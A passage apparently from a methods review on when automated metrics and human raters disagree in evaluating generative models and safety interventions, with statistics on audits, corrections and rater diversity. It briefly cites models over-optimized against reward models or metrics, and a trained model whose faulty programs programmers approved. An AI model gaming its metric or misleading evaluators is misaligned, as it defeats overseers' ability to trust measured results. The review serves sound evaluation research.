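With six results, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.82 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with anything from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The study found no evidence of a correlation (p = 0.96), which is much weaker than evidence that none exists.

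The result depends mostly on one of the six models, the first StyleGAN. Without it, the correlation would be −0.8. Truncation makes a generator's images more realistic but less varied, and FID penalises the lost variety. Dropping a model after seeing its awkward result would be bad practice, but a conclusion that depends this much on one model is fragile.

The same study's results for small pictures of objects show how unstable such figures are. The text reports a correlation of 0.6 between FID and the human scores of four models, which would mean that FID ranked them largely backwards, but the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.8. Zhou and colleagues seem to have swapped the figures for FID and another metric. Stein and colleagues' later study of 41 models is much better evidence that FID is unreliable.

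Small human samples can mislead in the same way. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) collected 60 ratings for each of 13 real photographs and 13 Stable Diffusion images, then repeatedly drew small subsets of the ratings. With only a few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the real photographs on matching the captions, but it scored lower with more ratings. They also found that a stable ranking of four models required more than 100 prompts, and many earlier papers had used fewer.

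### When disagreement is more likely

A metric may be less likely to agree with people if developers trained the model to raise that metric, if the model differs from the models researchers validated the metric on, or if the models being compared are close in quality.

The results for LAFITE, an image generator whose training objective used CLIP, fit the idea that training against a metric makes that metric less reliable. Otani and colleagues compared LAFITE's images with Stable Diffusion's and with real photographs. People's ratings are out of 5.

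| Images | CLIPScore | Match with the caption, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 0.82 | 3.73 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.78 | 4.35 |
| Real photographs | 0.76 | 4.78 |

CLIPScore ranked the three in the reverse of the human order. Training on CLIP cannot fully explain this, because Stable Diffusion also outscored real photographs, and its developers had not trained it to raise CLIPScore.

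Training against a metric doesn't always make it unreliable, and how heavily developers train against it seems to matter more than whether they do. When Roit and colleagues rewarded a model for summaries that an entailment checker accepted, people also found the summaries more faithful. In OpenAI's Reddit experiment, light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavy training made them much worse.

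The best evidence on unfamiliar models comes from Kamath and colleagues. They ran VQAScore with three vision-language models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, and compared each version with the same human labels. Each version judged images from older generators well, but its accuracy declined on generators newer than itself. Breaking the prompt into separate questions reduced the decline. Mun and colleagues found further signs that GenEval is out of date. They asked GPT-5.5 to review 227 of their system's images that GenEval had marked wrong, and it judged 190 of them correct, but no human checked its verdicts.

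Some metrics cope with unfamiliar outputs. On news translations into languages missing from its training ratings, COMET matched 97.3% of clear human verdicts, slightly above its overall accuracy. *DefaultShift* (2026) tested whether an automated evaluator still identified colours correctly in images from two accelerated generators, which produce an image in fewer steps. The evaluator's accuracy was 93.3% on the original model's images and 89.5% and 90.7% on the accelerated ones. These differences could be chance, but with only 300 images in the study, the larger drop could also be as much as 12 points, so this is weak evidence that the evaluator was unaffected.

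The explanation with the most quantitative support is that metrics and people disagree when models are close in quality, partly for a mathematical reason. If two models are equally good, sampling noise determines the winner in both the human test and the automated one, so even an unbiased metric would match people only half the time. But closeness can't explain the most striking conflicts, such as FID ranking SDXL last even though users chose it far more often than Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1.

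The table sorts some of the main cases by whether they fit each condition.

| Condition | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Developers trained against the metric | News summarizer trained only on ROUGE; heavily optimized Reddit summaries; Projected FastGAN's faces; LAFITE's images; search answers that earned a reward for copying | Lightly optimized Reddit summaries; Roit and colleagues' summaries; average toxicity after filtering with Perspective |
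| The model differs from those used for validation | GenEval on models from 2025; ROUGE after training on human feedback; ROUGE on GPT-3's news summaries; safety judges on replies rewritten as stories | COMET on new languages; colour checks on accelerated image generators; ROUGE on summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM |
| The models are close in quality | ROUGE differences under 0.5 points; translation systems that people could not separate; GenEval with long prompts | SDXL and FID; GPT-3, BRIO and ROUGE; Gemini, Bagel and GenEval |

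Every condition has exceptions, and the conditions overlap. Heavy training against a metric produces unusual outputs, so the Reddit summaries could count as evidence for the second condition as well as the first. Separating the two conditions would require models that produce equally unusual outputs but were not trained on the metric.

### Which comparisons reach publication

Researchers often wrote about the cases in the table because something had gone wrong, so counting its cells would not show how common disagreement is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that metrics and people disagree on 150 of 1,000 ablations. If researchers publish a detailed comparison for 40% of the disagreements and 4% of the agreements, readers will see 60 disagreements and 34 agreements, a disagreement rate of 64% rather than the true 15%. Any tendency to publish disagreements more often than agreements inflates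 the published rate.

Many potential disagreements go undetected. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 17 used only automated metrics. Of the 20 with a human evaluation, only four reported how many ratings each image received, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Even when a paper includes both automated metrics and human ratings, the two may not be directly comparable. For example, Saharia and colleagues used different prompts for the metrics and the human raters when they compared Imagen's text encoders.

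Researchers who introduce a metric have the opposite incentive, since they need to show that it agrees with people. In the original *GenEval* (2023) study, the metric agreed with people 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. *IGenBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated infographics, reports that its LLM judge disagreed with people on 12.1% of questions about how a chart encodes its data but on none about the order of items. Such checks are useful, but they test a metric when it is new, on models and prompts its creators chose.

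A development team can also miss disagreements because of how it chooses systems for human evaluation. Microsoft's translation team used BLEU to decide which new versions to send to human raters, so a version that translated better but had a lower BLEU score would usually not have reached them. To look for this effect, Kocmi and colleagues compared pairs of successive Microsoft versions with pairs made up of a Microsoft system and an outside one. Both comparisons include only pairs where human raters found a significant difference.

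| Metric | Two Microsoft versions (161 pairs) | Microsoft and an outside system (246 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| COMET | 98.1% | 98.4% |

BLEU looked almost perfect on the versions chosen partly by their BLEU scores, but not on the others. This evidence is indirect, because the Microsoft pairs may have been easier, and most other metrics also did well on them. Settling the question would require human ratings of the versions the team rejected.

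Developers who read outputs only after a metric improves have the same blind spot. They will find cases where the score rises and people see no benefit, but not real improvements that did not raise the score.

### Rates for safety interventions

The counts from translation, summarization and image generation do not measure how often metrics and people disagree about a safety intervention. The closest large study compares their verdicts on individual items. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 language models as judges on 20 datasets with existing human labels, a collection they call JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28 when sorting items into categories and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 when giving graded scores. Its results varied enormously:

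| What GPT-4o judged | Dataset | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply follows an instruction | LLMBar-natural | 0.84 |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | QAGS | 0.72 |
| Toxicity in chats | ToxicChat | 0.49 |
| Safety of medical answers | Medical-safety | 0.01 |
| Safety of conversations | DICES-990 | −0.24 |

Safety was among the worst areas for every judge. Some models refused to answer or gave explanations instead of verdicts, and the researchers replaced those answers with random ones. Random answers would pull kappa towards 0, but they can't explain a clearly negative value, which means the judge and the people agreed less often than chance would predict. People also found these conversations hard to classify. On DICES-990, the kappa between one person's labels and the group's combined labels was 0.27, compared with 0.74 on QAGS.

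These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A judge that agrees poorly with people on single items may also still rank two models correctly, as Han and Kim's results from Chatbot Arena showed. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore give a good reason to check a safety judge against people, but they don't give an error rate for comparing a model before and after an intervention.

Comparisons of whole models give mixed results. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective and human raters ranked detoxification methods in nearly the same order. For concept erasure, however, the top-ranked method depended on the automated grader. *ASSERT* (2026) found that the choice of LLM judge also affects which weakness a developer would try to fix. GPT-5.5 rated all three audited AI systems worst at avoiding false statements, while Grok 4.3 rated them worst at standing firm under repeated pressure.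 The study had few samples and did not test which judge people would agree with.

All three conditions for disagreement are common in safety work. Developers often train on the score they later report, interventions can give a model an unfamiliar style, and successive versions of a finished product may differ only slightly. COMET's 83% is therefore probably too optimistic for a small safety change graded by the classifier used in training. An independent metric and people will probably agree on the direction of a large change, as they did on detoxification, but neither estimate comes from a direct count.

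A direct count would need a fairly large and broad set of interventions, including unsuccessful ones, with human and automated verdicts on the same outputs. If the metric and people agreed on 18 of 20 interventions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Estimating a rate of about 90% to within 5 points would take around 140 interventions. Even that might not be enough for rare harms, because many comparisons would be ties, with no winner to agree on.

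## Which evidence should settle a claim about a safety intervention

There is no direct count of how often metrics and people disagree about safety interventions, so a developer with two conflicting results cannot look up which one is usually right. Some researchers hold that human judgment must decide, because the harm is to people. Others have shown that a cheap metric can pick the better of two systems more reliably than a small human evaluation. A developer can also reject both as general rules and ask, for each claim, whether a test has been shown to measure what the claim is about.

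### The case for human judgment

Welbl and colleagues argue that human judgment must define the benefit of reducing toxicity, because what ultimately matters is how a language model affects people. They accept a classifier's score as an easily obtained first indication.

On this view, a toxicity score is useful only because it usually predicts what readers would think, so when the score and the readers disagree, the score is wrong. For example, Perspective gave a description of a Belgian-style ale a score of 0.90, but that was no reason to conclude that the description was toxic.

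The argument is most convincing when the harm lies in how people react, as with insults or threats. It is weaker when readers cannot see the harm. A rater may be unable to tell whether instructions for making a poison would work, and the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study approved almost half of the trained model's faulty programs. These harms still affect people, but detecting them takes an expert, an experiment or an answer key.

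Unlike classifiers, human annotators can also be distressed by toxic text, so Welbl and colleagues let theirs opt out and tracked their well-being. The risk of distress limits how many outputs a team can reasonably ask people to read.

### The case for metrics

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, argue by contrast that an automatic metric can be better than human judgment for choosing between two systems. Human judgments may be right on average, but they vary a lot, so a small sample can favour the worse system. A metric is biased, but it can score thousands of outputs at almost no cost and gives nearly the same result each time. If the bias is small, the metric will pick the better system more often than a small sample of human judgments will.

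They tested this on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from four years of an annual competition. They repeatedly resampled the human ratings to estimate how often a human evaluation of a given size would pick the wrong system. BERTScore was as accurate as a human evaluation with about 600 judgments per system. It also showed a significant difference in over half of the pairs where the human ratings did not.

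Detecting a small improvement also takes many human judgments, because the quality of a single system's translations varies widely. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even if annotators always give the same translation the same score. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in the 2019 competition were within 3 points of one another. For ablations, which often compare similar systems, Wei and Jia suggest that metrics may be the only source of information.

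The advantage depends on the task. For summarization systems, ROUGE scored the worse system higher in 29.6% of pairs, compared with 6.7% for a repeat of the human evaluation. A significant difference in a metric shows only that the scores differ, and the metric may consistently score the worse system higher.

### How many human judgments beat a biased metric

The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose that human judgments are right on average and have a standard deviation of s, so that the average of n judgments has a variance of s²/n. Suppose also that a metric has a bias of b and scores so many outputs that its own variance is negligible. Human evaluation then has the lower expected squared error only when:

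s²/n < b²

A preference rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model, so each judgment counts as 0 or 1. If people are evenly split, the standard deviation s is 0.5. With 100 judgments, the typical human error is 0.5 ÷ √100, or 5 percentage points, so a metric with a bias of 3 points would give the better estimate. With 1,600 judgments, the typical human error falls to 1.25 points, and human evaluation would be better. The two are equally accurate at about 278 judgments.

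A bias that is the same for two models cancels out when we compare them, so b is how much the intervention changes the metric's error. Safety training can make b large if it changes a model's style.

To use the formula, a developer also needs to know b. Wei and Jia could measure the error of translation metrics because a competition had already collected thousands of human ratings per system, but a developer with a new kind of intervention has no such ratings.

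Human judgments can be biased too. If people's average error is h, the condition becomes h² + s²/n < b², and collecting more judgments reduces only the second term. Wei and Jia assume that h is zero, but it isn't when evaluators fall for convincing wrong answers, and using 10,000 such evaluators instead of 1,000 would not reduce it.

Squared error can also be a poor guide for rare harms. If 1.5% of outputs are harmful and a classifier reports 4%, 24 human judgments are enough to give a lower expected squared error than the classifier. But a sample of 24 outputs would contain no harmful ones about 70% of the time. The resulting estimate of zero would be closer to the true rate than the classifier's 4%, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether an intervention worked.

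### Checking each test against the claim

Both metrics and people should be treated as fallible because each has been right about one question and wrong about another, sometimes in the same study. Perspective was reliable for averages but not for high-scoring outputs, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught mainly the clumsier errors. It makes more sense to ask whether a test would have detected a particular failure in a particular set of outputs than whether people are generally better than metrics.

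Small details of the setup can change how well a metric agrees with human raters. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's scores tended to agree better with raters' judgments on continuations longer than the standard 20 tokens. A short limit gives raters little context, and it can cut a word in half so that the remaining letters look like an insult.

Developers often skip this check and rely on a judge's general reputation. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which introduces a safety training method, justifies using GPT-4o as a judge partly by citing earlier work in which GPT-4o agreed with people about 80% of the time. That agreement was measured on other models' replies, so it doesn't show how accurately GPT-4o judges replies from a model trained with the new method.

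*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) shows that a direct check need not take much work. The study tested whether models respond differently when the same request is written in another form, such as a mixture of English and Chinese. An annotator labelled 185 of the models' replies without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. The judge and the annotator agreed closely about which replies were unsafe (Cohen's kappa 0.86), and the judge was about equally reliable for each form of request. One annotator's labels are a weak standard, but the check covered the comparison the study was designed to make.

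A judge can also be accurate by one definition of safety and wrong by another. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A company that allows detailed medical advice, for example, cannot assume that a judge will apply its policy just because the policy is in the prompt.

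Human raters need the same kind of test. A developer can mix outputs with known errors into the batch and count how many the raters find. If they find only 60 of 100 planted errors, a report of very few errors in the remaining outputs is not very reassuring.

Treating metrics and human inspection as two measuring instruments is the most defensible of these positions, but the two do not carry equal authority. Where harm depends on how people are affected, a metric has to be checked against careful human judgment, because nothing else defines what the metric should measure. Metrics are then useful because they can be applied to more outputs than people can read.

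### Correcting a metric with a human audit

A developer can use a metric on every output and then correct its average with a smaller number of human verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = metric's average on all outputs + average of (human verdict − metric's verdict) in the audit

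The second term estimates the metric's bias and removes it. Survey statisticians had long used the same idea to combine a small sample with information about a whole population that was easier to collect.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 4.0% of a model's 50,000 outputs. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, the classifier flags 42 (4.2%) and human auditors judge 15 (1.5%) to be harmful. The estimated share of all outputs that are harmful is 4.0% + (1.5% − 4.2%) = 1.3%.

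The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the flags ÷ N)

Here n is the 1,000 audited outputs and N is all 50,000. The variance of the differences depends on how many of the 15 harmful outputs the classifier flagged. Suppose it flagged 12 of them. It then also flagged 30 harmless outputs and missed 3 harmful ones, and the results are as follows:

| Method | Estimated harmful share | 95% interval |
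|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.0% | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| Audit alone | 1.5% | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| Classifier with full correction | 1.3% | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| Classifier with weighted correction | 1.4% | 0.8% to 2.1% |

The classifier alone has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval reflects only sampling error, not bias. The full correction removes the bias but gives a wider interval than the audit alone. In the audit, the classifier was wrong about 33 outputs, more than twice the number that people found harmful, so the full correction adds more noise than information.

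The weighted correction comes from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018). It gives the metric less weight when the metric correlates poorly with human judgments, and in this example the weight is about 0.3. The classifier's flag rate was slightly higher in the audit than overall (4.2% compared with 4.0%), so the method lowers the human estimate by 0.3 × 0.2 percentage points, to about 1.4%.

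The method usually saves only a modest number of human judgments. Chaganty and colleagues showed that it reduces the number required by this factor:

(1 + γ) ÷ (1 − ρ² + γ)

ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human verdict on each output. γ measures how much people disagree about a single output, relative to how much the outputs differ in quality. For the overall quality of news summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would only halve the number of human judgments needed. Real metrics for summaries and answers to questions reduced that number by 7% to 13%. γ fell to 0.36 when people edited a summary until it was good instead of scoring it, but each judgment then cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15.

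Better judges have not removed the limit on how much human labeling an LLM judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for the most advanced models, adding an LLM judge helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would, and they found even smaller savings in practice. The main reason to combine judge scores with human labels is therefore to remove the metric's bias, though doing so also narrows the confidence interval somewhat.

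*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a related correction based on the judge's error rates. In the example, the classifier flagged 12 of 15 harmful outputs (80%) and 30 of 985 harmless ones (about 3%). If those rates hold for all 50,000 outputs, the observed 4.0% flag rate implies that about 1.2% of outputs are harmful. This correction works even if the proportion of harmful outputs in the audit differs from that in the full set, as long as the error rates are the same in both.

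Neither correction can make up for a badly chosen audit sample. If people check only flagged outputs, they won't see the harm that the classifier missed. If they check only outputs from the old model, the correction may be wrong for the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore recommends that researchers justify using one set of human labels for several models.

The methods also treat the human verdicts as correct. If raters miss persuasive errors, the corrected estimate will leave them out too, and its interval will look just as trustworthy. Correction also can't account for prompts that the test left out or faults that nobody asked the raters to look for.

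### Whose judgment counts

The corrected estimate also depends on who does the audit. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 people for careless work, leaving 104 verdicts on every conversation. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

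The researchers compared the crowd's majority verdict with a label from one of the company's safety experts, which five others had checked. The two disagreed about 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. Switching from expert labels to a crowd majority would therefore lower the measured unsafe rate by 26 percentage points without changing the chatbot.

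This does not mean that the crowd was careless or the experts were right. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a policy that ordinary users don't share. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because a conversation that 45 of 104 people consider unsafe counts as safe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combined these ratings with others on 990 more conversations to see which groups of raters differed. Race or ethnicity alone had little clear effect, but combinations of characteristics did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely than White men to call one unsafe. Indigenous raters also responded more strongly to severity than White raters. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered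 benign to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by 11 points. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the estimate for that group is uncertain.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found similar differences for images. They recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images together with their prompts. When raters were asked how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. When they were asked how harmful others would find it, the probability fell to 0.53. The wording of the question therefore affects the size of the measured gap between groups.

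Such averages can hide disagreements about particular kinds of harm. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary evaluations with five raters per image. Of 450 images involving bias or stereotypes, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that panels of all other raters passed. Raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers also missed many of the bias problems the diverse group saw.

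In DICES, the experts flagged far more than the crowd, so we can't assume that either experts or ordinary raters are always stricter. Both studies used difficult material, and Rastogi and colleagues chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the rates do not apply to typical outputs. Rastogi and colleagues also did not record the policy raters' backgrounds, so their study cannot separate the effect of policy training from that of experience.

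Language models are a poor substitute for a varied group of raters. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a particular group, its ratings had an average correlation of only 0.23 with that group's, compared with 0.02 without the instruction. A larger model might do better.

If the same people rate both models in an ablation, stable differences between groups of raters may cancel out. They will not cancel if the intervention removes one kind of harm and leaves another. For example, one group might consider a filter that removes nudity but not stereotypes a great success, while another considers it a minor one. An average over both groups would hide this difference, so a developer should report the results by group, with the number of raters in each.

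### When a second human evaluation disagrees

A different set of raters can pick a different winner. Wei and Jia describe a 2020 translation competition in which the first human evaluation of a pair of systems disagreed with most of the metrics, but a second sided with the metrics. They also cite research in which metrics agreed with professional linguists better than crowd workers did, probably because linguists notice errors that untrained raters miss. In both cases, a developer who trusted the first human result would have been wrong by the standard of more careful raters.

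Repeating an evaluation is often difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), which asked experts to judge how well language models handle executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It also notes that adding newer models becomes harder over time because the original experts are no longer available.

New human ratings, like new Perspective scores, are therefore hard to compare with old published ones. It is better for the same people to rate a mix of outputs from the original and changed models, without knowing which model produced each one. A second group can then rate a random sample of these outputs to show how much the result depends on the raters.

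### Matching the evidence to the claim

A developer with two conflicting results will be tempted to believe the one they prefer. This is harder if they have written down beforehand the exact claim and the result that would refute it. Four common claims need different evidence.

If people can recognise the harm, their blind verdicts on random outputs from the models with and without the intervention can refute the claim that the harm fell. If they can't, an answer key or a slower expert check should replace those verdicts. A metric can be enough evidence when the change is large, nobody used the metric in training, and a check on both models shows that its errors stayed about the same.

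Suppose a classifier's flag rate falls from 4.0% to 2.0%, but people find 15 harmful outputs per 1,000 before the intervention and 18 per 1,000 after it. The human results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. The developer should report that flags halved but people found no reduction in harm, and should not claim that the model became either safer or more dangerous.

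**The harm fell by a certain amount.** This claim requires accurate rates for both models, so a metric that only ranks them correctly is not enough. Suppose people find 30 harmful outputs per 1,000 before the intervention and 15 per 1,000 after it. The harm appears to have halved, but the reduction of 1.5 percentage points has a margin of error of 1.3 points. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 6,700 human verdicts per model, or somewhat fewer if combined with a good metric.

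If the metric and the audit give different effect sizes, the corrected estimate should be the main result, with the raw flag rates beside it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also recommends reporting the number of human labels, whether each model had its own set of labels, the judge's error rates, and which sources of randomness the interval includes.

No test can prove that a safety intervention made nothing else worse, but a single reproducible fault can refute that claim. Open-ended inspection is often the best way to find such a fault, as it was with DALL·E 2's images of CEOs. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative signals block a launch therefore makes sense.

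Good average scores cannot outweigh such a finding, and the lack of a significant decline is weak evidence that nothing declined. If people prefer the new model's ordinary replies in 49% of 400 comparisons, the true rate could be as low as 44%. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, list the qualities and groups tested, and say which losses the evidence can rule out. The developer should also report any fault that inspectors noticed but nobody has measured.

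Evidence from before release can cast doubt on the claim that an intervention's effect will hold in use, but it cannot confirm it, because users write different prompts from those tested and may look for ways around a safeguard. Testing the same request in several forms and languages helps. The strongest check is a random sample of real conversations after a limited release, scored the same way as the earlier test and audited by people.

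A live test can appear to contradict a laboratory test that the model failed, even when both are accurate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in 10% of unusually difficult conversations, and one real conversation in 2,000 is that difficult. A live sample of 5,000 conversations would contain no dangerous replies about 78% of the time. At a million conversations a day, the model would give about 50 dangerous replies daily.

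The developer should report both rates, how common the difficult conversations are, and how large a risk the live sample could have missed. Finding no dangerous replies in a live sample of 5,000 would only rule out a rate much above 6 in 10,000, which is 12 times the true rate, so it would be no reason to dismiss the laboratory failure.
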